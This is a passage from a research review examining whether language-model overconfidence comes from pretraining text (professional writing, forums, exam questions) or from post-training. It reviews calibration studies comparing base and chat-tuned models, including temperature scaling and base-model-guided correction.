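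Legal texts also use modal verbs for rights and duties. In "The tenant may end the lease" and "The landlord shall return the deposit", neither verb shows how sure the writer is. A judicial opinion mixes quoted statutes and the parties' arguments with the judge's ruling, and only the ruling is the court's answer. In a brief, boosters mostly reflect advocacy. A public legal-information page may state a rule flatly and then tell readers to consult a lawyer. That advice is a warning about the page's limits, but it contains no word that most lists of hedges would include.

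Finance researchers commonly use word lists that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald built for US company filings. The lists have separate categories for uncertainty words, strong modals such as "must" and weak modals such as "might". They avoid many of the errors of a general list, but a high count of uncertainty words doesn't necessarily mean the writer is unsure. When a company writes that its results "may differ materially" from its forecast, it is partly protecting itself against lawsuits. Hedging can also depend on the kind of claim. Analysts' reports contain forecasts, while personal-finance sites often explain rules, such as the annual limit on an Isa. If the sites hedge less, it could be because rules are more certain than forecasts.

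The claim that textbooks and public pages sound more certain than research and casework is plausible in medicine, law and finance. However, the medical counts give it little support, and testing it in law and finance requires comparable texts.

### How much of the training data is professional text

Even very flat textbooks would have limited influence if models saw few of them. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's regular copy of the public web. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained small classifiers to label 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and, separately, by format. They then looked at how the mixture changes under two filters that developers use to select better pages. The table gives each category's percentage of the text:

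| Category | Cleaned crawl | With the FineWeb-Edu filter | With the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (topic) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Finance and business (topic) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |

Health, finance and law together make up about 17% of the cleaned crawl, but most of that is not professional writing. A page on health could be a diet blog or an advertisement for vitamins. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, academic writing about health would be about 0.2% of the text and personal blogs about health about 1.5%. The true academic share could well be higher, because medicine produces a lot of research.

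The choice of filter can change the tone of a model's pretraining text. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, halves the share of finance text, more than doubles that of health text, and quadruples that of knowledge articles, a format that Wettig and colleagues define partly by its objective and neutral style. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. A base model trained on these pages may pick up some of a chatbot's manner before any post-training, which would make it harder to tell whether overconfidence comes from pretraining text or preference fine-tuning.

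Other corpora have different mixtures. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) examined more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found law and finance among the least common subjects, while home pages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of documents. Health was the most common topic in the ten billion web documents of *ClueWeb22* (2022). *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) describes a Polish corpus with 12.2% law and public affairs and 8.4% finance and commerce. The law share was 22% in the part its developers curated and 6% in the part from Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the largest single source in C4, a widely used cleaned crawl, was Google's patent database. Under the pretraining explanation, exam questions also contribute to overconfidence, but they need a separate search because these categories do not isolate them.

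### Forums: uncertainty in answers, certainty in questions

The pretraining explanation also attributes overconfidence to forum text, but *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) complicates that account. In its first experiment, a model was given trivia questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and had to continue an answer that began with one of 50 openings. Of these, 31 were hedges such as "I think it's", 18 were boosters such as "I'm certain it's", and one was a bare "It's". The experiment used 200 questions from each of three trivia sets and 53 questions about capital cities. All had one-word answers, so that the researchers could measure the probability the model gave to the right one.

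Their main model was GPT-3 davinci, a base model. Averaged over the four sets, it was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% after boosters. Single phrases made a bigger difference. On one trivia set, davinci got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". On the capitals, "We realize it's" brought accuracy down to 14%, while many other openings gave a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on other OpenAI models:

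| Model | Right after boosters | Right after hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

Only Ada, the smallest model, did better after boosters. The last two models had been post-trained, and both still had the gap, although it was smaller than in davinci.

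Something other than certainty may have lowered the scores. The worst openings used verbs like "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. After these, davinci was right 34.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% after the other openings. Many of the hedges also mentioned a source, and one of them, "Online says it's", gave the best result on the first trivia set, at 66%. On another set, "Undoubtedly it's" and "With 100% confidence it's" were among the ten best prompts. Adding any opening usually lowered accuracy. With none, davinci scored 62.5% on the first set, higher than with 49 of the 50 openings.

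Percentages in the prompt were also a poor guide to accuracy. After "I'm 90% sure it's", the model was right 57% of the time on the same set. Accuracy generally peaked when the prompt gave a figure between 70% and 90%, and dropped at 100%.

To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues searched The Pile, a public pretraining corpus, and counted a few phrases in its Stack Exchange section, which comes from a network of question-and-answer sites. The rates below are per million words. The last row subtracts "I know" from their booster counts:

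| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be" | 222 | 436 |
| Seven boosters, such as "I know" and "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| The same boosters without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

People who answered questions used hedges about twice as often as people who asked them, while askers used boosters more than twice as often as answerers. This suggests why "We know it's" might make a model less accurate. In text like this, expressions of certainty often come from someone who is stuck, so a wrong answer is a more natural continuation.

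The finding about boosters depends almost entirely on "I know", as the last row shows. That phrase is an unreliable sign of certainty because a simple search for it also finds "How do I know whether" and "as far as I know". The finding about hedges is more robust. Excluding "I think", the most common of the five hedges, the other four still appear about twice as often in answers, at 134 per million words against 60.

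Writers also often use these markers for purposes other than expressing a degree of belief. Zhou and colleagues read samples of 100 posts and found that people asking questions used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or appeal to the other members, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People answering used "I think" 25 times to politely give an instruction or a correction. Of 100 examples of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed full certainty.

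This evidence counts against the claim that forums teach models to sound confident. A chatbot takes the role of the answerer, and on Stack Exchange answerers hedge more than askers. If a chat-tuned model hedges less than forum answers do, either other text or post-training must have outweighed the influence of the forums. But a model that copied the forum hedges would not necessarily be better calibrated, because people use many of them to be polite.

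A weaker form of the pretraining explanation may still hold. Zhou and colleagues counted five hedging phrases and found about 64 uses per thousand answers, so at least 93% of answers contained none of them. A model may therefore learn from forums to answer in plain statements, though rarely to write "I'm certain". But the five phrases don't include "may", "perhaps" or "probably", and a fuller count could find far fewer unhedged answers. Much of Stack Exchange is also about programming, where readers can test an answer at once, so forums on law or medicine may sound different.

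### Why frequency does not prove influence

Zhou and colleagues did not alter the training data, so they could only suggest that models imitate the patterns in The Pile. Ulmer and colleagues examined this link more directly by comparing how often markers appear in text with how often chatbots use them. They counted markers in samples of news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found that the mix differed by source. They then asked six commercial chatbots questions from a range of academic subjects. Markers that were common in the texts tended to be common in the answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order.

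A correlation like this could arise without any influence from those particular texts. "Might" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any English prose, so almost any two collections will show some correlation. Ulmer and colleagues also did not know whether the texts they counted were in the chatbots' training data. And the chatbots had all been through post-training, so the result can't show which stage of training produced their habits.

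Total counts are also a poor guide because a language model predicts the next token from the text before it, so its answer to a question about a drug dose should depend mainly on patterns from similar passages. A few hundred flatly worded pages about the drug could have a large effect on that answer, even if ten thousand cautious philosophy papers have none. To show that the text causes the tone, researchers would have to change the training text and retrain the model, or trace a particular answer back to the documents that shaped it.

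## Checking the training data for exam questions that always have an answer

Pretraining text could also teach overconfidence through exam questions. In licensing exams, question banks and worked solutions, almost every question has a definite answer, which is rarely "cannot be determined". Exam writers include the facts a candidate needs, but people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease often leave out a fact that the answer depends on. A model that has learned from exams may answer anyway.

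Next-token training would reinforce this habit, because it pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. If "cannot be determined" is the correct answer to one exam question in a thousand, a base model should learn to give it a probability of about 0.1%. The model is then calibrated for exams, but it would decline far too rarely if one in five questions from users lacked a necessary fact. On answerable questions, the probabilities of options A to D can still match how often each option is right, so exam text explains why models rarely decline to answer better than it explains inflated token probabilities.

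### Searching for exam questions

An overlap check cuts each test question into short strings and searches a corpus for them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at each word, and calculated

$$\eta=\frac{\text{strings that occur in the corpus}}{\text{all strings in the question}}$$

A question counted as "dirty" if η, the share of its strings that occur in the corpus, was at least 80%. For example, if a bar-exam question yields 120 strings and 102 of them occur in the corpus, η is 85% and the question is dirty.

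MMLU is a multiple-choice test of dozens of subjects, including law, medicine and accounting. Xu and colleagues found that 13.2% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty in The Pile and 27.7% in DCLM-baseline, a larger filtered crawl. One finance question, about extending customers' credit from 30 to 60 days, appeared on a web page with its four options and "Ans: A". Across MMLU and other tests, 82.6% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format.

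Their 24 benchmarks did not include MedQA (US medical licensing questions), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) or a dedicated set of bar-exam or CFA questions. *MedLLM* (2026) checked its medical web corpus against MedQA and MedMCQA and found no exact copies. Only 22 of roughly 1.2 million passages shared 20 consecutive words with a benchmark, and on inspection these were stock biomedical phrases. But that is one selected corpus for one small model, and an exact search misses reworded questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore used a web search engine, assuming that a question that is online is probably in some model's training data. The web search detected known copies more accurately than exact searches of open corpora did.

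A low overlap would not rule out the exam explanation, because a corpus with no MedQA questions could still contain millions of others in the same style, which would teach the same habit. Researchers could run a more useful check by sampling question-answer passages on medicine, law and finance from an open corpus and counting how many have "cannot be determined" as the answer or include a request for a missing fact. To find bar and CFA questions, they could search for "which of the following" near terms such as "consideration" or "duration", then read the matches.

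When a developer keeps its corpus private, researchers can only test the model for signs that it memorized the text. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models the answer options of medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on about a quarter of 2,576 questions, and the weakest model on 9.3%. The models may have inferred some of these questions rather than remembered them, because four distinctive drug names can reveal the topic. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) reports a harder test, in which older models had to guess a hidden wrong option. GPT-4 succeeded on 5.6% of MedQA questions and Llama 3 on 3.1%. Token probabilities aren't conclusive either. In *OLMo-Detect*,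 the best methods for telling whether a model had trained on a text scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the same questions without the answer options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some questions may be ambiguous without their options, but chatbot users rarely supply any. If a model's confidence matched its multiple-choice accuracy and did not change when the options were removed, the model would be about 31 points overconfident on the open versions.

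### Question-answer data in late pretraining

Developers also deliberately add question-answer pairs and instruction data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites evidence that a model needs much less instruction tuning later if just 1% of its training samples are instructions.

OLMo is the best-documented case because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every stage. The late-pretraining pool in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) has 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of instruction data, and 1.26 billion tokens of questions and answers from Stack Exchange. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a mix of 100 billion tokens for the next version:

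| Material | Share of tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads | 5.9% | 101 million |
| Other synthetic question-answer pairs | 8.0% | 27 million |
| Instruction data | 6.1% | 16 million |
| Web pages, papers, code, mathematics and reasoning traces | 80.0% | 92 million |

The question-answer pairs make up 14% of the tokens but 54% of the documents because they are short, with the Reddit items averaging about 58 tokens each. The developers made the Reddit items by having GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academic forums as multiple-choice questions. A commenter's "I think" could easily disappear when the comment becomes the correct option. The developers wanted to improve exam performance, and in a trial, training on a mix that was half Reddit questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points over training on web pages alone.

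The instruction data includes examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set. The developers left out the chat markup and separated the messages with blank lines. The released Olmo 3 base model has therefore been trained to write an assistant's replies, in plain text, before post-training starts. The developers also removed passages that overlapped with their benchmarks. This helps prevent inflated test scores, but the remaining data still includes text in exam format.

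Meta and Alibaba release Llama and Qwen models without the full training data, so outsiders cannot make the same table for them. If a Qwen base model answers every question, it may have learned to do so from ordinary web text or from material like that in Olmo's training data.

Text seen late in pretraining can have a lasting effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reran the late pretraining of a small OLMo 2 model with thousands of extra documents, chosen by coin flip from matched pairs. Seeing a paper, encyclopedia page or forum post once raised the model's probability per token by about 2% on average, relative to the documents left out. After the full post-training recipe, 89% of the effect remained. This shows that a trace of particular documents survives post-training, but a habit of always answering might not be as durable.

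### Exams that break the pattern

If models have learned that every exam question has an answer among its options, they should do badly when it doesn't. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step:

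| Model | Right on the original | Right on the altered version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o (range) | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. However, the altered questions may simply be harder, because a model has to rule out every other option instead of recognising a familiar one. "None of the other answers" is also a definite answer, so a model can pass this test without answering "I don't know".

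The replacement option needs careful wording. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the correct options of MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". But deleting an option removes no facts from the question, so a model that works out the missing diagnosis has good reason to reject the new option and would be marked wrong for doing so. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests missing answers and missing information separately. Claude Opus 4.8 got 92 of 100 original MedQA questions right. It recognised the missing answer in 82 of 100 questions with the correct option removed, and the lack of information in 80 of 100 with necessary context removed. The prompt stated that one of the options covered such cases.

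MetaMedQA (Maxime Griot and colleagues, 2025) also tests both. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) describes its 1,373 questions, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". An ordinary option is correct for 1,096 questions, "None of the above" for 115, and "I don't know" for 162. The last group includes malformed questions and 100 about a fictional organ. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) also used a fictional organ to separate exam technique from medical knowledge.

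Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol and quote earlier results for GPT-4o. The figures for GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5 come from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), in which the models also had to judge whether they needed more information:

| Model and prompt | Chose "None of the above" when correct | Chose "I don't know" when correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no warning | not given | 3.7% |
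| GPT-4o, warned that some questions may be unanswerable | not given | 44.4–51.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, asked whether it needed more information | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5, asked whether it needed more information | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, no warning | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol, the newest of these models, got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right but chose "I don't know" much less often than GPT-5.5. The prompt is a likely reason, since asking whether more information is needed suggests that it might be. GPT-4o's improvement after a warning supports this explanation. These models can often identify an unanswerable question, but they tend to respond as though an answer exists unless the prompt suggests that there might not be one.

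This assumption accounts for most of GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence on the test. Its stated confidence averaged 97.3%, but it was right 82.7% of the time, a gap of nearly 15 points. Of its 237 errors, about 148 were on the 162 questions it should have declined. An ordinary licensing exam has no such questions, so it would not have revealed these errors.

Lack of a warning is not the whole explanation, though. In PubMedQA, a set of research questions about medical abstracts, "maybe" is always one of the three options, and the prompt defined it as inconclusive evidence. "Maybe" was correct for 55 of the 500 test questions, but GPT-6 Sol chose it for only about a quarter of those 55.

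### Why chat-tuned models cannot identify the cause

Every model in these tests had been through post-training, so GPT-6 Sol's 8.6% could have come from exam text on the web, question-answer pairs in late pretraining, example responses that always give an answer, or grading that rewards guesses, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to fixed options. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, post-trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies rather than to please human raters. Jev still chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of the unanswerable MetaMedQA questions, so preference fine-tuning does not seem to be necessary for the failure. But TypeSafe AI has not disclosed Jev's training data, and its post-training may also have included exam questions with definite answers.

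A base model would be more informative. If GPT-6 Sol's base version also chose "I don't know" for about 9% of the unanswerable questions, its pretraining would be enough to explain the failure. If the base version chose it for 50%, post-training must have suppressed that answer. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison using simple sums with two options, both wrong. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B avoided both options 99% of the time and the chat-tuned version 16%, but another chat-tuned model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RLHF, avoided them 100% of the time. Results on sums may not carry over to medicine.

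Late pretraining could still be responsible for a base model's failure, so the comparison also needs a checkpoint from before that stage. OLMo has one, and the method that Banaei and colleagues used could test the exam explanation directly. Researchers would run late pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, once with ordinary question-answer pairs and once with some of those pairs rewritten to omit a necessary fact and give "cannot be determined" as the answer. They would then post-train both models identically and test them on MetaMedQA. If the second model declined more of the unanswerable questions but not many more of the ordinary ones, the difference would have to come from the training text.

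## Comparing the calibration of a base model and its chat-tuned version

When a developer releases both the base and chat-tuned versions of a model, researchers can test the two explanations directly by giving both versions the same questions. They have done this many times since 2022. The results clearly favour the post-training explanation for token probabilities but are more mixed for stated confidence.

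### Reading confidence off the answer letters

The usual test is multiple choice. The prompt gives a question and four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". Researchers read off the probability the model assigns to each of the tokens A, B, C and D. They take the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. They then calculate accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the base model and the chat-tuned version over a large set of questions.

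The comparison doesn't require either version to write anything, which helps because base models are bad at following instructions. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested only chat-tuned models because many base models did not answer in the requested format, a letter followed by a full stop.

The comparison needs accuracy as well as ECE, because a chat-tuned model could become overconfident if its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed the same.

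Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of the test at Anthropic, on base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions where one might expect errors repeated in the training text to inflate confidence. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But the models were well calibrated only when they saw the lettered options before choosing, and both accuracy and calibration got significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Chat-tuned models also do badly on questions with that option, so post-training can't be the only source of the weakness.

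Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at RLHF-trained versions of these models. Those versions seemed badly miscalibrated, although a simple correction, temperature scaling, largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) described a similar decline in calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that post-training, and RLHF in particular, harms the good calibration of base models.

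### Separating tuning from the chat template

Earlier studies had tested chat-tuned models only inside the chat template, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out. Two things therefore changed at once between the base version and the chat-tuned one: the model's parameters and the format of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated them by testing six pairs of open models on MMLU in three conditions. They gave the base version a plain prompt, then gave the chat-tuned version the same plain prompt, and finally put the chat-tuned version inside its template. The table gives the ECE in each condition, and accuracy in the first and last:

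| Model | Base | Chat-tuned, plain prompt | Chat-tuned, with template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat-tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
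| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7, so tuning accounts for over four-fifths of the increase. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template added another 1.1. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but Luo and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for similar pairs on MMLU, and the chat-tuned versions' confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. Post-training therefore seems to have raised confidence more than accuracy.

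Model families differ in ways the average doesn't show. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 0.066, rises to 0.118 with tuning and reaches 0.167 with the template, so each step adds about 0.05. In the larger Llama model, the template adds slightly more than the tuning. Tuning alone raises Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384, and the template then raises it to 0.421. In Qwen3 4B, the template makes almost no difference.

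The last figure for Gemma 3 4B is about as bad as it could be. The model got 42% of the questions wrong, so its ECE would be 0.42 if it had put 100% on every answer it chose. This assumes that the ECE covers only the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as covering all four options, but the ECE would then be only 0.21, because the rejected options, each given 0%, would be correct 14% of the time on average. The published figures fit only an ECE calculated from the chosen answers.

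The study did not test base models inside a chat template, so it is unclear whether the markup raises confidence in any model or only in one that has learned from post-training how an assistant's turn usually looks. The "base" version may also have seen question-answer data in late pretraining, but that would probably make the two versions more alike, so it is a poor explanation for a gap this large.

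These results are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining text generally inflates token probabilities, but not against the claim that it sets the tone of the answers.

### Higher confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template matters partly because it labels the answer as the assistant's. To test this, they gave each chat-tuned model an MMLU question with one of its answer options and asked whether that option was correct. The option appeared in the assistant's turn in one version, as if the model had given it, and in the user's turn in the other.

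They measured confidence in three ways. The first, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues and is the probability of the token for "true" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct. The second is a stated percentage. The third is a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted into a number. Confidence was higher by all three measures when the option was in the assistant's turn. The table shows the average difference in percentage points:

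| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU with options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the assistant label works as a sign of correctness, because a model normally gives an answer only if it found that answer probable. A model that mainly flattered its users would be more confident in the user's answers than in its own. The multiple-choice test presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's answer, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the effect doesn't depend on any reasoning that led to the answer.

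The prompts differed in more than the label. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, one version used "your answer" and the other used "the answer", so the pronoun may account for some of the difference. The label also can't fully explain why the template raised the letter probabilities, because the researchers measured those before the model answered.

Kadavath and colleagues noted that their base models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. Base models still tend to rate their own sampled answers as more plausible, but this can happen without a label showing who wrote them, since a model samples answers to which it assigns high probability. The chat template adds an explicit label, and models normally learn what it means in post-training. The part of the overconfidence that depends on this label would therefore be hard to attribute to textbooks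 or web pages.

### Asking for a percentage

The pretraining explanation does better with stated confidence, because the percentages that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got from base models were already poor. The table gives average ECE over the six pairs:

| Measure | Base | Chat-tuned, plain prompt | Chat-tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Chat-tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
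| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

For percentages, the base models' error was nearly two-thirds as large as that of the chat-tuned models in normal use. Post-training increased the error, but it was already large.

However, the design makes the base models look worse calibrated than they might be in practice. The researchers had each model rate all four options separately, three of which were wrong. Suppose a base model outputs "80%" whatever the question. Its average confidence is 80%, but only 25% of the options are right, so its ECE is 0.55. If it instead rated only the answers it would choose, and chose correctly 81% of the time, as the base version of Qwen3 30B did, the same "80%" would be almost perfectly calibrated.

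The 0.393 therefore shows that base models state high percentages for wrong options they are given, but not how much they would overrate their own choices. The latter matters more to a person who asks a chatbot about a lease and then asks how sure it is. Researchers could measure it by having base models rate only their top answers and reporting the signed gap.

The same base models were much better calibrated on P(True), with an average ECE of 0.096. They had information that could separate right options from wrong ones, but their written percentages mostly did not reflect it. This makes sense if models learn to write percentages from text, since few web pages or textbooks give an answer followed by an accurate estimate of the chance that it is right.

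Despite its weaknesses, researchers have recommended using stated confidence instead of token probabilities for chat-tuned models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally made Llama-70B's token probabilities less well calibrated. Across three datasets, asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a confidence level and then applying temperature scaling generally worked better than using token probabilities, often cutting expected calibration error by more than half.

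Later results are mixed. Tan and colleagues tested three chat-tuned models on four sets of questions with short written answers and on MMLU. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 13 of the 15 cases. In the main MMLU comparison by Luo and colleagues, stated confidence had a higher ECE for three of four chat-tuned models. The type of question may be part of the reason, since a multiple-choice letter has a single token probability, unlike a written answer. Being better calibrated than a chat-tuned model's token probabilities is not difficult, and the stated confidence in Tan and colleagues' tests still had errors of 0.15 to 0.48.

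### Sharper probabilities or lost information

A chat-tuned model can have a high ECE for two different reasons. Tuning may have pushed the base model's probabilities towards 0% or 100%, while still leaving doubtful answers with lower probabilities than reliable ones. Or it may have erased the difference in probability between doubtful and reliable answers. The first problem is easy to reverse, and the standard method is temperature scaling.

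A model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Setting τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher τ makes them more even. Researchers choose the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on questions with known answers, then use it on new questions. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

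Suppose a base model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and tuning multiplies all its logits by 2.5. The probabilities become about 91%, 6%, 3% and 0.2%. Applying a temperature of 2.5, which divides the logits by 2.5, restores the original probabilities exactly. The same temperature largely fixed the calibration of the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, which suggests that tuning had mostly sharpened the probabilities.

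Tuning does not have to be this uniform. In the earlier three-drug example, reward training with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) changes the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1%. No single temperature undoes this exactly, although τ = 4.5 comes close, giving 60%, 26% and 13%.

A low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't prove that the information survived, because a model that is equally confident in every answer can also reach an ECE of zero. The test therefore also needs a measure of ranking, usually AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

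Plaut and colleagues measured this for 14 chat-tuned models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Six of them show the range:

| Chat-tuned model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |

In a later version of the study, which covered 15 models, Plaut and colleagues found that most gave probabilities above 95% even where they were right only 60% of the time. But the better models tended to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

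The models' confidence scores are good enough to help decide which answers to withhold. Plaut and colleagues gave models 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 1.7 points per 100 questions when it answered everything. The researchers then used just 20 questions with known answers to pick a confidence cut-off, and counted every answer below it as declined. The score rose to 27.0, but with 61% of the questions declined.

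More accurate models were better at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B were right equally often, yet their AUROC scores differ by 16 points. Tuning may have removed more of SOLAR's information about which answers were right, or its base model may have had less to begin with. Determining which would require AUROC scores for the base versions.

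Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was close to zero. Within a family, however, larger models tend to be better calibrated. Tan and colleagues found that expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter version of chat-tuned Qwen2.5 to 0.21 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Both findings can hold if tuning differs between families. For example, Plaut and colleagues noticed that the Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than the Llama 3 models despite very similar accuracy.

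### Using the base model to correct the chat-tuned one

If tuning mostly sharpened the probabilities, researchers should be able to use the base model to find the right temperature without checking which answers are correct. Luo and colleagues tried this by choosing the temperature τ that brought the chat-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

Luo and colleagues' first attempt made the chat-tuned models underconfident, because the two versions sometimes choose different options. For example, the base model might give 50% to option A and 20% to option B, while the chat-tuned model chooses B. The 20% reflects the base model's uncertainty, but post-training usually improves accuracy, so B is right more often than that. Matching the chat-tuned model's confidence to the 20% therefore pushes τ too high. To avoid this, they used only the questions on which both versions chose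 the same option.

When the researchers adjusted one temperature per subject to match the base model, chat-tuned Gemma 3 12B's ECE on MMLU fell from 23.7% to 8.6%. This drop of nearly two-thirds is what one would expect if tuning had mainly exaggerated the base model's confidence. Temperatures fitted to marked answers gave an ECE of 9.7%, though with few marked questions for each subject. The three other models in the main comparison had similar errors after matching, between 7.8% and 9.5%. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because the researchers calculated ECE separately for 57 subjects, with an average of about 250 test questions each.

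Tan and colleagues extended the idea to written answers. In their BaseCal method, the chat-tuned model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens, given the question. On TriviaQA, this lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 7B.

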